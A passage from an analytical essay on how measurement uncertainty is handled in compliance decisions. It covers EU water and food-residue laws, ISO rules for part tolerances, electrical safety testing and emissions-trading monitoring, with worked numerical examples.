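An inspector caps the deduction after a contractor has produced an imprecise result. EU law on water and food applies earlier, setting the minimum precision and sensitivity a test method must have before a laboratory may use it for official monitoring. Methods that fall short should therefore produce no results to dispute. The water and food rules differ in how they treat the remaining uncertainty.

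### Surface water and the exceedance a laboratory cannot see

*Commission Directive 2009/90/EC* (2009) sets the criteria for methods used to monitor rivers, lakes and other waters under the EU's main water law. A method's expanded uncertainty (k = 2) may be at most 50% at the level of the environmental quality standard, which is the limit value for a pollutant in the water. Its limit of quantification may be at most 30% of the standard. If the standard is 10 nanograms per liter (ng/l), the uncertainty at that level may be up to 5 ng/l and the limit of quantification up to 3 ng/l.

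The second criterion addresses a problem that a ceiling on uncertainty does not. A laboratory cannot reliably measure a concentration below its limit of quantification, so it reports the result only as "less than" that limit. When it calculates an average, it must enter half the limit for each such result. If the average is below the limit, the laboratory reports it as "less than" the limit too.

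Suppose a river carries 8 ng/l of a pollutant for six months of the year and 16 ng/l for the other six. The true average is 12 ng/l, 20% over the standard of 10 ng/l. The table shows what four laboratories would report if they took monthly samples and made no random errors.

| Limit of quantification (ng/l) | Value entered when the river is at 8 | Value entered when the river is at 16 | Calculated average | Reported average |
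|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 16 | 11 | Less than 12 |
| 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Less than 18 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Less than 30 |

Only the first laboratory reports an exceedance, and it is also the only one that meets the 30% criterion. The third laboratory's substitute values average 9, just under the standard. If the authority treats "less than 18" as a pass, it in effect raises the standard from 10 to 18, because this laboratory never gives a number for an average below 18. This happens without a subtraction rule and without anyone declaring an inflated uncertainty.

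With a limit of quantification of 3 ng/l, an average too low to quantify is below 3 ng/l, well within the standard. Entering 1.5 ng/l for an unmeasurable sample misstates its concentration by at most 1.5 ng/l, or 15% of the standard. The "less than" wording is needed for the fourth laboratory, whose substitute value of 15 ng/l would otherwise put even a river with none of the substance over the standard.

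Mostly member states stand to gain here, since their authorities appoint the laboratories and they must also bring their waters up to standard. According to Smart Water Magazine (2026), only around 29% of surface water bodies in the EU have good chemical status. A state whose laboratories cannot detect a pollutant has fewer failures to report and fewer clean-ups to pay for. This incentive is theoretical, and the example is not evidence that any state has acted on it.

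The 2009 directive has no decision rule. If a state compares the annual average with the standard directly, the 50% ceiling is fairly harmless, because twelve independent samples with a standard uncertainty of 2.5 ng/l each give an average with a standard uncertainty of only 0.7 ng/l. If a state first subtracts 5 ng/l from the average, a river averaging 14 ng/l passes a standard of 10 ng/l. As with the ceilings for chimneys, a laboratory with 45% uncertainty would then let the state subtract more than one with 10%, though both meet the ceiling.

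Limits on groups of pollutants are harder to protect. When a standard applies to the sum of several substances, the laboratory enters zero, not half the limit of quantification, for each substance it cannot quantify. If the standard for a group of 25 substances is 10 ng/l and each is present at 0.6 ng/l, the true total is 15 ng/l, but a laboratory with a limit of quantification of 1 ng/l for each substance reports a sum of zero. Entering half the limit would be no better, because the sum would be 12.5 ng/l even for a river with none of the substances in it, and that river would fail.

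A limit of quantification of 1 is well under 30% of this group's standard, and the directive sets no separate figure for the members of a group. The problem is current because a revision of EU water law, announced in May in the European Commission's *New EU law to better protect water enters into force* (2026), added new substances to the lists of pollutants. According to Smart Water Magazine's summary, they include a group of 25 PFAS, the long-lasting industrial compounds known as "forever chemicals".

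### Drinking water: a ceiling on uncertainty and no deduction

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) on drinking water uses the same 30% criterion for the limit of quantification but sets the uncertainty ceiling for each substance individually. With k = 2, the ceiling is 15% of the limit value for nitrate, 25% for copper, 30% for arsenic and mercury, 40% for benzene and 50% for PFAS. Unlike the chimney rules, the directive specifies that the uncertainty in the table "shall not be used as an additional tolerance" to the limit values. The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2015/1787* (2015) already contained this rule.

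The limit value for arsenic is 10 micrograms per liter (µg/l), so a laboratory may have an expanded uncertainty of up to 3 µg/l. Suppose a supplier's water truly contains 12 µg/l and its laboratory has the maximum allowed uncertainty, equivalent to a standard uncertainty of 1.5 µg/l. Without a deduction, a test would detect the exceedance about 91% of the time. If the supplier could deduct 3 µg/l from the result, only a result above 13 µg/l would count as an exceedance, and the chance of detection would drop to 25%.

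The declared uncertainty therefore does not affect the verdict. A supplier gains nothing if its laboratory inflates the figure from 2 to 3, and above 3 the method no longer qualifies.

Under simple acceptance rules, real measurement noise can let a bad sample pass by luck, but it can also make a compliant supplier's water fail. With a limit of 10 µg/l, water at 9 µg/l fails about 25% of the time if the standard uncertainty is 1.5 µg/l, but only about 2% of the time if it is 0.5 µg/l. A supplier near the limit has to buy a better analysis, treat the water a little more, or put up with false alarms.

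For a contaminant in drinking water, this is a sensible way to divide the risk, because a false alarm does much less harm than months of unnoticed arsenic. The argument would be weaker if a single result over the limit always led to a heavy fine.

The wording leaves two small loopholes. First, the sentence forbids using the uncertainty "laid down in Table 1", so a supplier might argue that it may still deduct its laboratory's own, smaller uncertainty. That reading would defeat the purpose of the sentence, because suppliers would again benefit from using less precise laboratories. Second, laboratories must report at least as many significant figures as the limit value has, which is two for arsenic. A laboratory that reports only two can round 10.4 down to 10. This creates a hidden tolerance of up to 5%, although it is the same for every laboratory.

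The directive also treats some groups of substances more carefully than the surface water rules do. For trihalomethanes and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, each a group of four substances, the performance criteria apply to each substance at a quarter of the group's limit. For the pair tetrachloroethene and trichloroethene, they apply at half. This prevents a laboratory from missing a whole group because the concentration of each substance is slightly too low to measure. The drinking water limit for PFAS covers the sum of 20 substances, and laboratories must follow separate technical guidelines for it, which the Commission published in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes historic step to confront PFAS contamination in drinking water* (2026).

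### Veterinary drugs: a decision limit that rises with the noise

Official laboratories also test meat, milk, eggs and other animal products for residues of veterinary drugs. For an authorized drug, the limit value is the maximum residue limit. The rules for these tests are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021), which replaced a decision from 2002. A sample is non-compliant if its result is equal to or above the decision limit, which the regulation calls CCα (CC-alpha). For authorized drugs, the laboratory can calculate it as

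CCα = maximum residue limit + 1.64 × u

where u is the laboratory's own standard uncertainty at the limit and 1.64 is the one-sided factor for 95% confidence.

This is the subtraction rule in another form, so a laboratory with greater measurement uncertainty gets a higher decision limit. The table assumes a maximum residue limit of 100 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg), an unbiased method, and the same standard uncertainty at all concentrations.

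| Standard uncertainty (µg/kg) | Decision limit (µg/kg) | Finding for a sample truly at 140 | Finding for a sample truly at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 116 | 99% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 141 | 48% | 2% |
| 40 | 166 | 26% | 3% |

The regulation keeps laboratories out of the last row by limiting the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. Between 10 and 120 µg/kg, the limit is 25% when one laboratory repeats the analysis under varying conditions. If the laboratory bases its uncertainty on this scatter alone, its decision limit cannot exceed 1.41 times the maximum residue limit. The regulation permits more scatter at low concentrations, so the highest possible decision limit ranges from 1.26 times the residue limit above 1,000 µg/kg to 1.49 times below 10 µg/kg.

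Laboratories that meet the criterion can still differ widely in how often they miss exceedances. One that just meets it misses a 40% exceedance about half the time, while one with a standard uncertainty of 10 hardly ever does. The regulation also requires laboratories to keep the decision limit "as close as possible" to the residue limit, but it doesn't specify a number.

Permitted bias matters at least as much as permitted noise. At 10 µg/kg and above, a laboratory's average result for a reference material may differ from the certified value by up to 20% either way, even after correction for drug lost during extraction. If a method with a standard uncertainty of 10 reads 20% low, a sample truly at 140 gives results around 112, and the chance of a finding falls from 99% to 33%. That is lower than the chance at the noisy but unbiased laboratory in the third row. At 1 µg/kg and below, the average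 result may be up to 50% low but only 20% high.

The same regulation handles noise differently in two other situations. The first is screening, a quick test that decides which samples need confirmatory analysis. A screening method may wrongly clear at most 5% of non-compliant samples, and the lowest concentration it detects with that reliability must be below the residue limit. In practice, the laboratory sets the trigger for confirmation at least 1.64u below the limit. With a limit of 100, the trigger is at most about 84 if u is 10 and 59 if u is 25. A noisier laboratory therefore has to send more compliant samples for confirmation, at its own cost.

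The second is a prohibited drug for which EU law sets a reference point for action, a concentration at which authorities must act. The laboratory's decision limit must be at or below the reference point, and the permitted risk of a false finding is 1%. The laboratory can calculate the decision limit as its lowest calibrated concentration plus 2.33 times the standard uncertainty. If the reference point is 0.5 µg/kg, a laboratory whose standard uncertainty is 10% of the concentration can start its calibration at about 0.41 µg/kg, while one with 30% has to start at 0.29 µg/kg or lower. In both cases, greater uncertainty makes the laboratory's work harder and leaves the law as strict as before. The rule for authorized drugs might have worked the same way if the Commission had fixed the decision limit itself.

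Farmers cannot seek out a noisy official laboratory, because the authorities decide where samples go. But the laboratories and the states that fund them have an incentive to tolerate noise, because older instruments are cheaper to keep and a higher decision limit means fewer findings to investigate.

### Pesticide residues: one deduction for every laboratory

From 1 January 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/765* will apply a fixed deduction to pesticide results above the maximum residue level. Every official laboratory will deduct 50% of the result, or 20% for copper, whatever its own uncertainty is. Each laboratory must show that its expanded uncertainty is no larger than this default. In the regulation's example, the maximum residue level is 1 and the result is 2.2. Deducting 1.1 leaves 1.1, which is still above the maximum, so the lot fails.

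The default comes from years of comparative tests among EU laboratories, so it doesn't depend on the uncertainty each laboratory declares. That avoids the circularity of the Environment Agency's ceilings for metals in chimney gas, which the agency took from the contractors' own figures.

The drawback is that the rule is very lenient, because a batch passes with any result up to twice the permitted residue level. As with any fixed deduction, a more precise laboratory will more reliably pass batches that are over the permitted level but below twice that level. Suppose a batch truly contains 1.5 times the permitted level. A laboratory whose standard uncertainty is 25% of the concentration finds a breach about 9% of the time, and one with 10% almost never does.

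The Commission allowed an exception for residues that could make someone ill quickly. If the estimated intake from a meal or a day's food exceeds the acute reference dose, the amount considered safe over that period, the authority may use the laboratory's own smaller uncertainty or a lower coverage factor. A result of 1.8 against a maximum residue level of 1 passes under the default, because deducting 50% leaves 0.9. With a laboratory uncertainty of 20%, 1.44 remains and the lot fails. Under this exception, a less precise laboratory again gives the trader more leniency, but the authority chooses the laboratory and the default caps the deduction.

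### Where the criteria are weak

A laboratory can meet the criteria in a validation study and do worse in daily work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2052* (2024), which amended the rules for veterinary drugs, requires a laboratory to analyze at least 18 replicates at each concentration to establish its precision. Eighteen replicates still give only a rough estimate. If the results are independent, a method whose true coefficient of variation is 30% will appear to meet the 25% criterion about one time in five. Validation samples are often clean material to which the laboratory has added a known amount of the drug, and a residue that has passed through an animal can be harder to extract.

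Continuing checks reduce this risk. A residue laboratory must run control samples with every batch, and water laboratories must take part in proficiency tests, in which an outside organizer sends them samples to analyze. But a method that misses the criteria is not automatically barred. The 2024 amendment requires the laboratory only to analyze and record the effect of any deviation from the tables for trueness and precision. Any pass mark also gives a laboratory close to it a reason to understate its uncertainty.

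Minimum standards can also become the norm. A surface water laboratory that could achieve an uncertainty of 15% meets the same criterion at 50%, and a residue laboratory that lets its scatter drift from 10% to 25% still complies. Regulators may then adjust the minimum to match what laboratories do. The 2021 regulation required the scatter of back-to-back analyses to be no more than two thirds of the tabulated maximum. In 2024 the Commission changed this to "usually below two thirds" because some laboratories could not meet the requirement. A higher percentage can still mean a stricter requirement. The maximum uncertainty for lead in drinking water rose from 25% of the limit in 2015 to 30% in 2020, but the 2020 directive will also halve the limit from 10 to 5 µg/l, so the permitted uncertainty will be smaller in absolute terms.

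Old methods can stay in use for a long time as well. Residue laboratories had until 10 June 2026 to bring older methods up to the 2021 criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/731* (2026) extended the period to 31 December 2027, because many laboratories would not have revalidated all their methods in time despite four years of effort. Until then, the 2002 performance criteria apply to those methods. A stricter deadline would have left some drugs with no approved test, so the delay is easy to defend, but it means the 2021 criteria will not bind every laboratory until more than six years after the Commission adopted them.

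The most serious weakness concerns substances that no method can measure well enough. For surface water, if no method meets the criteria, the state must use the "best available techniques not entailing excessive costs". A state cannot use this exception merely because a qualifying method is expensive. But the directive does not define excessive costs, and the state judges them, pays them, and benefits if the cheaper technique cannot detect the pollutant. A new standard far below the old one can put a substance into this category immediately, and the 30% criterion then gives no protection until chemists develop a method that meets it.

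Residue law partly addresses a related problem, which arises when vets may use a drug in a species for which it has no residue limit. The laboratory borrows a limit set for another species or product and has to detect a fraction of it. The 2021 regulation sets this fraction at half, with a target of a tenth where feasible. Guidance from the EU's reference laboratories (EURL, 2025) sets the minimum performance at a quarter, which in principle requires laboratories to test their methods on samples down to a tenth. These rules give laboratories a numerical target, which the surface water exception does not.

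The harm an exception does also depends on the decision rule. In drinking water, laboratories may have a measurement uncertainty of up to 60% for benzo(a)pyrene, a carcinogen found in coal tar, and up to 80% for some pesticides. The limit for benzo(a)pyrene is 0.010 µg/l, so an uncertainty of 60% is 0.006 µg/l. If water contains 0.015 µg/l, a test detects the exceedance about 95% of the time, because the supplier may not deduct the uncertainty from the result. If the supplier could deduct it, the chance would be 37%.

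## Manufactured parts: uncertainty counts against whoever makes the claim

A supplier of machine parts may measure a part to show that it matches the drawing, and a customer who sends it back may measure it to show that it does not. Under the default rule in ISO 14253-1, uncertainty counts against the party that measures to make a claim. The standard was published as ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) and adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). The rule covers tolerances (the permitted ranges for dimensions such as a diameter) and the permitted errors of measuring instruments.

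To prove that a part conforms, a supplier must therefore narrow the tolerance by its own measurement uncertainty and get a reading inside the narrowed range (a proof-of-conformity rule). A customer who wants to prove nonconformity must widen the tolerance by its own uncertainty and get a reading outside the widened range (a subtraction rule).

### A 20-millimeter shaft

Suppose a drawing specifies a shaft diameter of 20.00 ± 0.05 mm. The supplier's standard uncertainty is 0.006 mm and the customer's is 0.012 mm. The 2017 edition requires a 95% probability that the claim is true. If the errors are normally distributed, this requires a margin of about 1.65 standard uncertainties at each limit, or 0.010 mm for the supplier and 0.020 mm for the customer.

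| Measured diameter (mm) | If the supplier measures it | If the customer measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.93 | Cannot prove conformity | Can prove nonconformity |
| 19.93 to 19.96 | Cannot prove conformity | Cannot prove nonconformity |
| 19.96 to 20.04 | Can prove conformity | Cannot prove nonconformity |
| 20.04 to 20.07 | Cannot prove conformity | Cannot prove nonconformity |
| Above 20.07 | Cannot prove conformity | Can prove nonconformity |

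The two ranges where neither party can prove its claim total 0.06 mm, compared with 0.08 mm for the range where the supplier can prove conformity. If the supplier measures 20.045 mm, the shaft has only about an 80% chance of conforming, so the supplier may not ship it as conforming. If the customer measures 20.06 mm, there is about an 80% chance that the shaft is too thick, but the customer has to keep it.

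The 1998 and 2013 editions used the full expanded uncertainty, with k = 2, as the margin. The 2017 edition puts the whole 5% risk on one side, because a shaft that measures close to one limit has practically no chance of being beyond the other. Shakarji and Phillips (2015), in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, calculated that the new margin would usually be 82.5% of the old one. In the example, the supplier's margin drops from 0.012 to 0.010 mm and the customer's from 0.024 to 0.020 mm. ISO's reason for the change was that the old margin made production unnecessarily expensive. The change raises the risk at the edge of the acceptable range from 2.3% to 5%.

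The factor increases again when the uncertainty is large compared with the tolerance. A supplier with a standard uncertainty of 0.0255 mm can prove conformity only with a reading of exactly 20.00 mm, because the risk is then 2.5% on each side. With any larger uncertainty, no reading can prove conformity.

### Why both parties gain from precision

Suppose the supplier's shafts have true diameters that average 20.00 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.025 mm. About 4.6% of the shafts are outside the tolerance. The next table shows how many the supplier has to hold back under the ISO default. The last column shows the highest reading at which it could ship a shaft if its uncertainty widened the tolerance instead, as a plant's uncertainty effectively raises its emission limit under the subtraction rule.

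| Supplier's standard uncertainty (mm) | Highest reading it can ship under the ISO default | Share of shafts it has to hold back | Highest reading it could ship if uncertainty worked in its favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 20.045 | 7% | 20.055 |
| 0.006 | 20.040 | 12% | 20.060 |
| 0.012 | 20.030 | 28% | 20.070 |

Under the default, a supplier that switches from a gauge with an uncertainty of 0.012 mm to one with an uncertainty of 0.003 mm can sell another 21 of every 100 shafts. If uncertainty counted in the supplier's favor, the better gauge would lower the highest reading the supplier is permitted.

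The customer has the same reason to measure well. If a shaft's true diameter is 20.08 mm, the customer can prove nonconformity 34% of the time with a standard uncertainty of 0.024 mm, 80% with 0.012 mm and over 99.9% with 0.006 mm. A rule that always favored the customer would remove this incentive, because a poor gauge would let the customer reject more good shafts. If the customer could narrow the tolerance by its own uncertainty, it could reject any shaft that measured above 20.03 mm with an uncertainty of 0.012 mm, but only those above 20.045 mm with 0.003 mm.

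The Bureau of Indian Standards text counts uncertainty against the party making the claim, whether that party measures in-house or uses an outside laboratory. A supplier that picks an imprecise laboratory therefore has fewer shafts to sell, whereas a plant that picks an imprecise stack tester may get a larger deduction.

The supplier gains from declaring too small an uncertainty, as under any proof-of-conformity rule, and here the customer does too. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), a companion standard for disputes over the declared uncertainty, says that the customer most commonly questions the supplier's calculation. Less often, a supplier questions the customer's calculation after a rejection. Whoever prepared the calculation has to justify each part of it. The parties can then settle on one of the two figures, follow a set procedure or bring in a third party. ISO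 recommends agreeing on the uncertainty before signing the contract, since two people with different experience and assumptions can honestly arrive at different figures.

### Gaps in the default

The default gives a verdict even when neither party can prove its claim, but the verdict depends on who is measuring. A shaft that measures 20.045 fails when the supplier checks it before delivery and passes when the customer checks it afterward. The supplier therefore has to keep shafts that probably conform, and the customer may have to accept some that probably don't. ISO (1998) advised the parties to agree in advance on how to handle results close to a limit, and the current edition repeats the advice.

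The parties can agree on a transition zone between acceptance and rejection. ASME (2001), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard on decision rules, gives an example that combines such a zone with strict acceptance and simple rejection. For the supplier's gauge in the shaft example, readings up to 20.04 would pass, readings above 20.05 would fail, and those in between would be in the transition zone. The parties could agree to sell shafts in that zone at a lower price or measure them again with a better instrument.

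Resellers have a particular problem because they are first a customer and then a supplier of the same part. Suppose a reseller measures a shaft at 20.05 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.006 mm. It would need a reading above 20.06 mm to prove nonconformity to its supplier, and one of 20.04 mm or less to prove conformity to its own customer, so it can prove neither. ISO suggests that the reseller use its supplier's test result to prove conformity, which works only if the customer trusts that result. A better gauge would narrow the range of readings that prove neither, but not eliminate it.

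The default also applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. They may choose a different probability if they record it in writing, for example in the contract or on the drawing. A buyer with many suppliers to choose from can demand 99.9%, which lowers the supplier's highest acceptable reading from 20.04 to about 20.03. It can also insist on rejecting every shaft that measures above 20.05 on its own gauge. If the buyer's uncertainty is 0.012 mm, it would then reject a good shaft at 20.04 about 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% under the default, and the supplier would bear the loss caused by the buyer's poor gauge.

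There are also good reasons to depart from the default. *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014), like OIML, treats the choice of decision rule as a business decision. Suppose scrapping a shaft costs $5 and delivering a bad one costs $50. The supplier should then ship any shaft with less than a 10% chance of being bad, which requires a margin of only 1.28 standard uncertainties. If a bad shaft could wreck a $5,000 machine, the acceptable chance falls to 0.1% and the margin rises to 3.09 standard uncertainties. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2012) covers other rules for cases where the default might not be the most economical.

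The default also ignores what the supplier knows about its production. In the example, a reading of 20.04 carries a 5% risk of nonconformity if nothing else is known. Knowing that most of the supplier's shafts are close to 20.00 lowers the risk to about 2%. Suppliers with well-controlled production therefore hold back more good parts than a 95% standard requires.

### Electrical products and the accuracy method

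Laboratories that test the safety of electrical products usually ignore uncertainty when they compare a result with the limit, but they restrict which instruments they use. IECEE's *Application of Uncertainty of Measurement to Conformity Assessment Activities* (2004) called this the "accuracy method". IECEE runs an international scheme in which certification bodies accept each other's test reports. It then had about 60 of these bodies in more than 40 countries.

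In IECEE's example, a power supply rated at 5 volts must deliver 4.75 to 5.25 volts (within 5% of its rating). The laboratory keeps the input voltage and the load within 2% of their rated values and the room within 2 degrees of 23°C. Its voltmeter is accurate to 0.5%, well within the 1.5% the scheme allows. The meter reads 5.1 volts, so the power supply passes, and the laboratory does not need to calculate an uncertainty.

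The limit on meter error prevents a bad meter from hiding a large fault. If a meter reads 1.5% low, the most the scheme allows, a power supply that delivers 5.33 volts can still just pass. A meter that reads 10% low could pass a supply that delivers 5.83 volts, but the laboratory may not use such a meter.

This method is now in the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Application of measurement uncertainty to conformity assessment activities in the electrotechnical sector* (IEC Guide 115, 2023). The 2023 edition renamed it from "accuracy method" to "simple acceptance". The instruments must meet the accuracy requirements in the test standard or, if it has none, IECEE's default values. The guide lets laboratories consider only the uncertainty from the measuring equipment, so differences between individual products can go uncounted. IECEE's 2004 text treated those differences as negligible,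 and laboratories tested a single sample unless the standard required more.

IEC argues that exceeding a limit slightly does not create an immediate hazard, and that the committees that wrote the safety limits knew laboratories compared results directly with those limits. This is reasonable if the instruments are at least as good as the committees assumed. As with drinking water, the declared uncertainty does not affect the verdict, but a manufacturer can still benefit from a lucky measurement. A product exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing, and that chance would rise to 75% if the manufacturer could try a second laboratory after a failure.

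Simple acceptance suits this scheme partly because one laboratory's result settles the matter. It would cause more disputes if both parties measured. If a shaft is exactly at its upper limit and the two parties measure it independently, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the supplier's reading passes it and the customer's fails it. Under the ISO default, the chance that the supplier proves the shaft conforms and the customer proves it doesn't is about 1 in 400.

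Simple acceptance is weaker without a limit on the instruments. IECEx's *ExTAG Guide for application of measurement uncertainty to conformity assessment activities* (2021), which covers equipment for places with explosive gases, also uses simple acceptance. It says the uncertainty should be acceptable but does not define acceptable. IECEx considers a general maximum impossible because laboratories use different equipment to measure different quantities. An assessor who finds a poor instrument may only suggest that the laboratory look into an improvement. UKAS's objection that simple acceptance alone is not a valid decision rule therefore applies here.

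IECEx relies instead on safety factors in the product standards. A laboratory sets off an explosion inside an enclosure, measures the pressure, and later tests the enclosure at a higher pressure. If the factor is 1.5 and the pressure gauge reads 10% low, the later test is still at 1.35 times the true explosion pressure. A safety factor can make up for measurement error, but a less accurate gauge leaves a smaller margin.

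A direct comparison can also hide how close a result was to the limit. Under *Decision Rule* (2022), a policy of the commercial testing company TÜV Rheinland, the report leaves out the uncertainty unless the customer requests it or the standard requires it. Someone who reads only "pass" cannot tell whether another laboratory would probably have reached the same verdict.

### When the customer is a regulator

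According to ISO, customers increasingly rely on their suppliers' quality systems to avoid the cost of inspecting parts twice. These customers resemble an environmental regulator that relies on a plant's own measurements. But a customer who stops inspecting still discovers many bad shafts when they don't fit, and can then measure them. If a plant's emissions were 10% over the limit last month, the regulator can no longer measure them.

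ISO wrote the standard for suppliers and customers, so applying it to regulators is an analogy. Under the standard's principle, if a plant has to show that it complies, the plant's uncertainty counts against it. If the regulator has to show a breach, it can use only its own measurement and must deduct its own uncertainty. For example, a more precise radar lets the police ticket drivers closer to the speed limit.

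Chimney rules mix the two cases. The regulator makes the claim, but it uses the plant's reading and often deducts the plant's uncertainty. If a regulator checked shafts this way, it would reject those above 20.06 mm when the supplier's uncertainty was 0.006 mm, but only those above 20.07 mm if the supplier let its uncertainty double. The deduction protects the supplier from errors it could reduce.

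The regulator could take its own measurements, but this helps only if it wants to find breaches. Official residue laboratories already deduct their own uncertainty, as the customer does under the ISO standard. But a state that would prefer fewer findings has little reason to reduce that uncertainty, whereas a company buying shafts has to use the bad ones it fails to reject.

Requiring the plant to prove compliance from its own readings would reward precision, but for some pollutants the measurement methods are too imprecise. INERIS found that the uncertainty of the reference method for hydrogen chloride was as large as the daily limit for incinerators, so only a reading of zero would prove compliance. A plant that understated its uncertainty would also have no customer to challenge it. The regulator would have to check the calculations and sometimes send a team to measure at the chimney,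 and the uncertainty of the team's measurements would count against the regulator.

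## Greenhouse gas accounting: making the reporter pay for uncertainty

A plant in an emissions trading system reports its emissions for the year and gives up one allowance, a tradable permit, for every tonne. Each tonne missing from the report saves the plant money, so a deduction for uncertainty would reward every plant for measuring badly, whereas under a pass-or-fail limit it would reward only plants close to the limit. The EU and US trading systems therefore allow no such deduction, and both charge plants for gaps in their data. A seller of carbon credits earns money for each tonne of emissions it claims to have avoided, and uncertainty reduces the number of tonnes it can claim.

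### Precision tiers in the EU Emissions Trading System

The EU Emissions Trading System covers power plants and heavy industry. For plants that measure carbon dioxide continuously in the chimney, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets four tiers of maximum permissible uncertainty: 10%, 7.5%, 5% and 2.5% of annual average hourly emissions. The strictest tier for nitrous oxide is 5%. Plants that calculate their emissions from fuel use have separate tiers.

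Larger emitters have to measure more precisely. Plants in category A, which emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year, need at least tier 2. Bigger plants normally need the highest tier for their main sources.

Suppose a plant emits 1 million tonnes a year, an allowance costs €80 and the monitor has no bias. The plant owes about 1 million allowances whether its uncertainty is 2.5% or 7.5%, though the bill is less predictable at 7.5%. If the plant could deduct the uncertainty from its reported emissions, it would owe about 975,000 allowances with the better monitor and 925,000 with the worse one, so the worse monitor would save it about €4 million a year.

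An operator can still gain from a monitor that reads low. A monitor that consistently reads 2% low stays within the top tier's limit and saves this plant €1.6 million a year. Operators calibrate these monitors under EN 14181, as they do for other pollutants, so they also benefit here from a reference laboratory whose measurements are low.

A plant may use a lower tier if the required one is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. The largest plants can drop one tier and the others up to two, but never below tier 1. Under the 2018 rules, the benefit of an improvement is the reduction in uncertainty times the plant's average annual emissions, valued at €20 per tonne. For a plant that emits 200,000 tonnes a year, cutting uncertainty from 5% to 2.5% counts as 5,000 tonnes, worth €100,000 a year, and the operator can refuse an upgrade that costs more. At a reference price of €80, the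 cut-off would be €400,000. A less accurate monitor increases the calculated benefit of replacing it, so having a poor one doesn't help the operator refuse an upgrade.

Missing data cost the operator money. The regulation fills a missing hour of concentration readings with the average for the period plus twice the standard deviation. If the carbon dioxide in a chimney averages 200 grams per cubic meter with a standard deviation of 15, each missing hour is filled in as 230 grams. At a gas flow of 1 million cubic meters an hour, the extra 30 grams add 3,000 tonnes to the report and €240,000 to the bill over 100 missing hours. The standard deviation includes real changes in the plant's operation, so the operator of a plant with highly variable emissions pays more for the same gap. If special circumstances applied when the data went missing, the operator can use the average and standard deviation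 from a period that reflects them.

When a monitor turns out to be less precise than the approved monitoring plan requires, the operator has to notify the authority and use the highest tier it can still achieve, or a conservative estimate, until it can follow the plan again.

### Expensive gaps and one-way corrections in the United States

The US Acid Rain Program, which EPA began in 1995, required power plants to hold one allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted. Its monitoring rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and EPA has reused them for other trading programs. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, who worked at EPA, describe the rules in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006).

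When a monitor is out of service, the plant has to enter a substitute value for every missing hour. The value depends on the monitor's availability, the share of operating hours with valid data. The table shows the rule for long gaps in sulfur dioxide readings. In the example, a unit emits 1 ton an hour and loses 100 hours of data. In the preceding 720 hours of valid data, its hourly emissions had a 90th percentile of 1.3 tons, a 95th percentile of 1.4 and a maximum of 1.8. It can emit at most 4 tons an hour. The example assumes a constant gas flow and a price of $300 a ton, roughly the 2004 auction price.

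| Monitor availability | Substitute value for a long gap | Tons reported for 100 hours | Cost of the extra tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of recent readings | 130 | $9,000 |
| 90% to 95% | 95th percentile of recent readings | 140 | $12,000 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent reading | 180 | $24,000 |
| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | 400 | $90,000 |

In the first two rows, the plant uses the average of the hours just before and after the gap if that is higher. For short gaps, it uses that average alone, so routine maintenance costs little. The cost rises most steeply for plants that neglect their monitors. It also depends on the allowance price. At $30 a ton, the cost in the last row would be only $9,000.

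EPA also makes plants correct for monitors that read low. In a relative accuracy test audit, a testing team measures the chimney gas at least nine times alongside the monitor. If the monitor reads significantly lower than the reference method, the plant has to multiply its later readings by a correction factor. If the monitor reads high, the plant gets no correction and pays for the extra tons until it fixes the monitor.

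For example, suppose the reference results average 100, the monitor averages 96, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3. With nine runs, a shortfall is significant if it exceeds 2.306 × 3/√9, or 2.3. The shortfall is 4, so the plant multiplies its readings by 1 + 4/96, or 1.042. If the unit reports 10,000 tons a year, the correction adds 417 tons, worth $125,000.

If the standard deviation were 6, the shortfall would have to exceed 4.6, and the monitor would avoid the correction. EPA's Method 301 has the same weakness, because noise hides bias. But Part 75 also counts noise against the plant, because it calculates relative accuracy as the shortfall plus the margin for random error, divided by the reference average. The first monitor scores 6.3% and the second 8.6%. Schakenbach and colleagues explain that a plant scoring 7.5% or better needs only one audit a year instead of two,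 so the plant with the noisier monitor needs a second audit. Above 10%, the monitor fails. A monitor that passes can therefore read at most about 5% low without a correction. Relative accuracy in audits under these programs averaged 2.5% or better in 2006, which left little room for hidden bias.

A testing firm's mistakes can also count against the plant. Sometimes a firm carries out an audit incorrectly and the plant learns only weeks later that it failed, so it has to use the substitute values. In a European chimney calibration, by contrast, a careless laboratory may increase the plant's deduction.

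Running short of allowances is much more expensive than buying them. In 2004 the owners of four units paid about $1.4 million in automatic penalties for 465 tons that their allowances did not cover. Allowances for those tons would have cost $139,500 at the auction price. A plant with a large block of substitute data therefore has good reason to buy allowances for tons it probably never emitted.

### Carbon credits and the conservativeness principle

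A carbon credit represents one tonne of emissions avoided or removed. The buyer usually uses it to justify a tonne of its own emissions. If the seller overstated the reduction, total emissions are therefore higher than they would have been without the sale.

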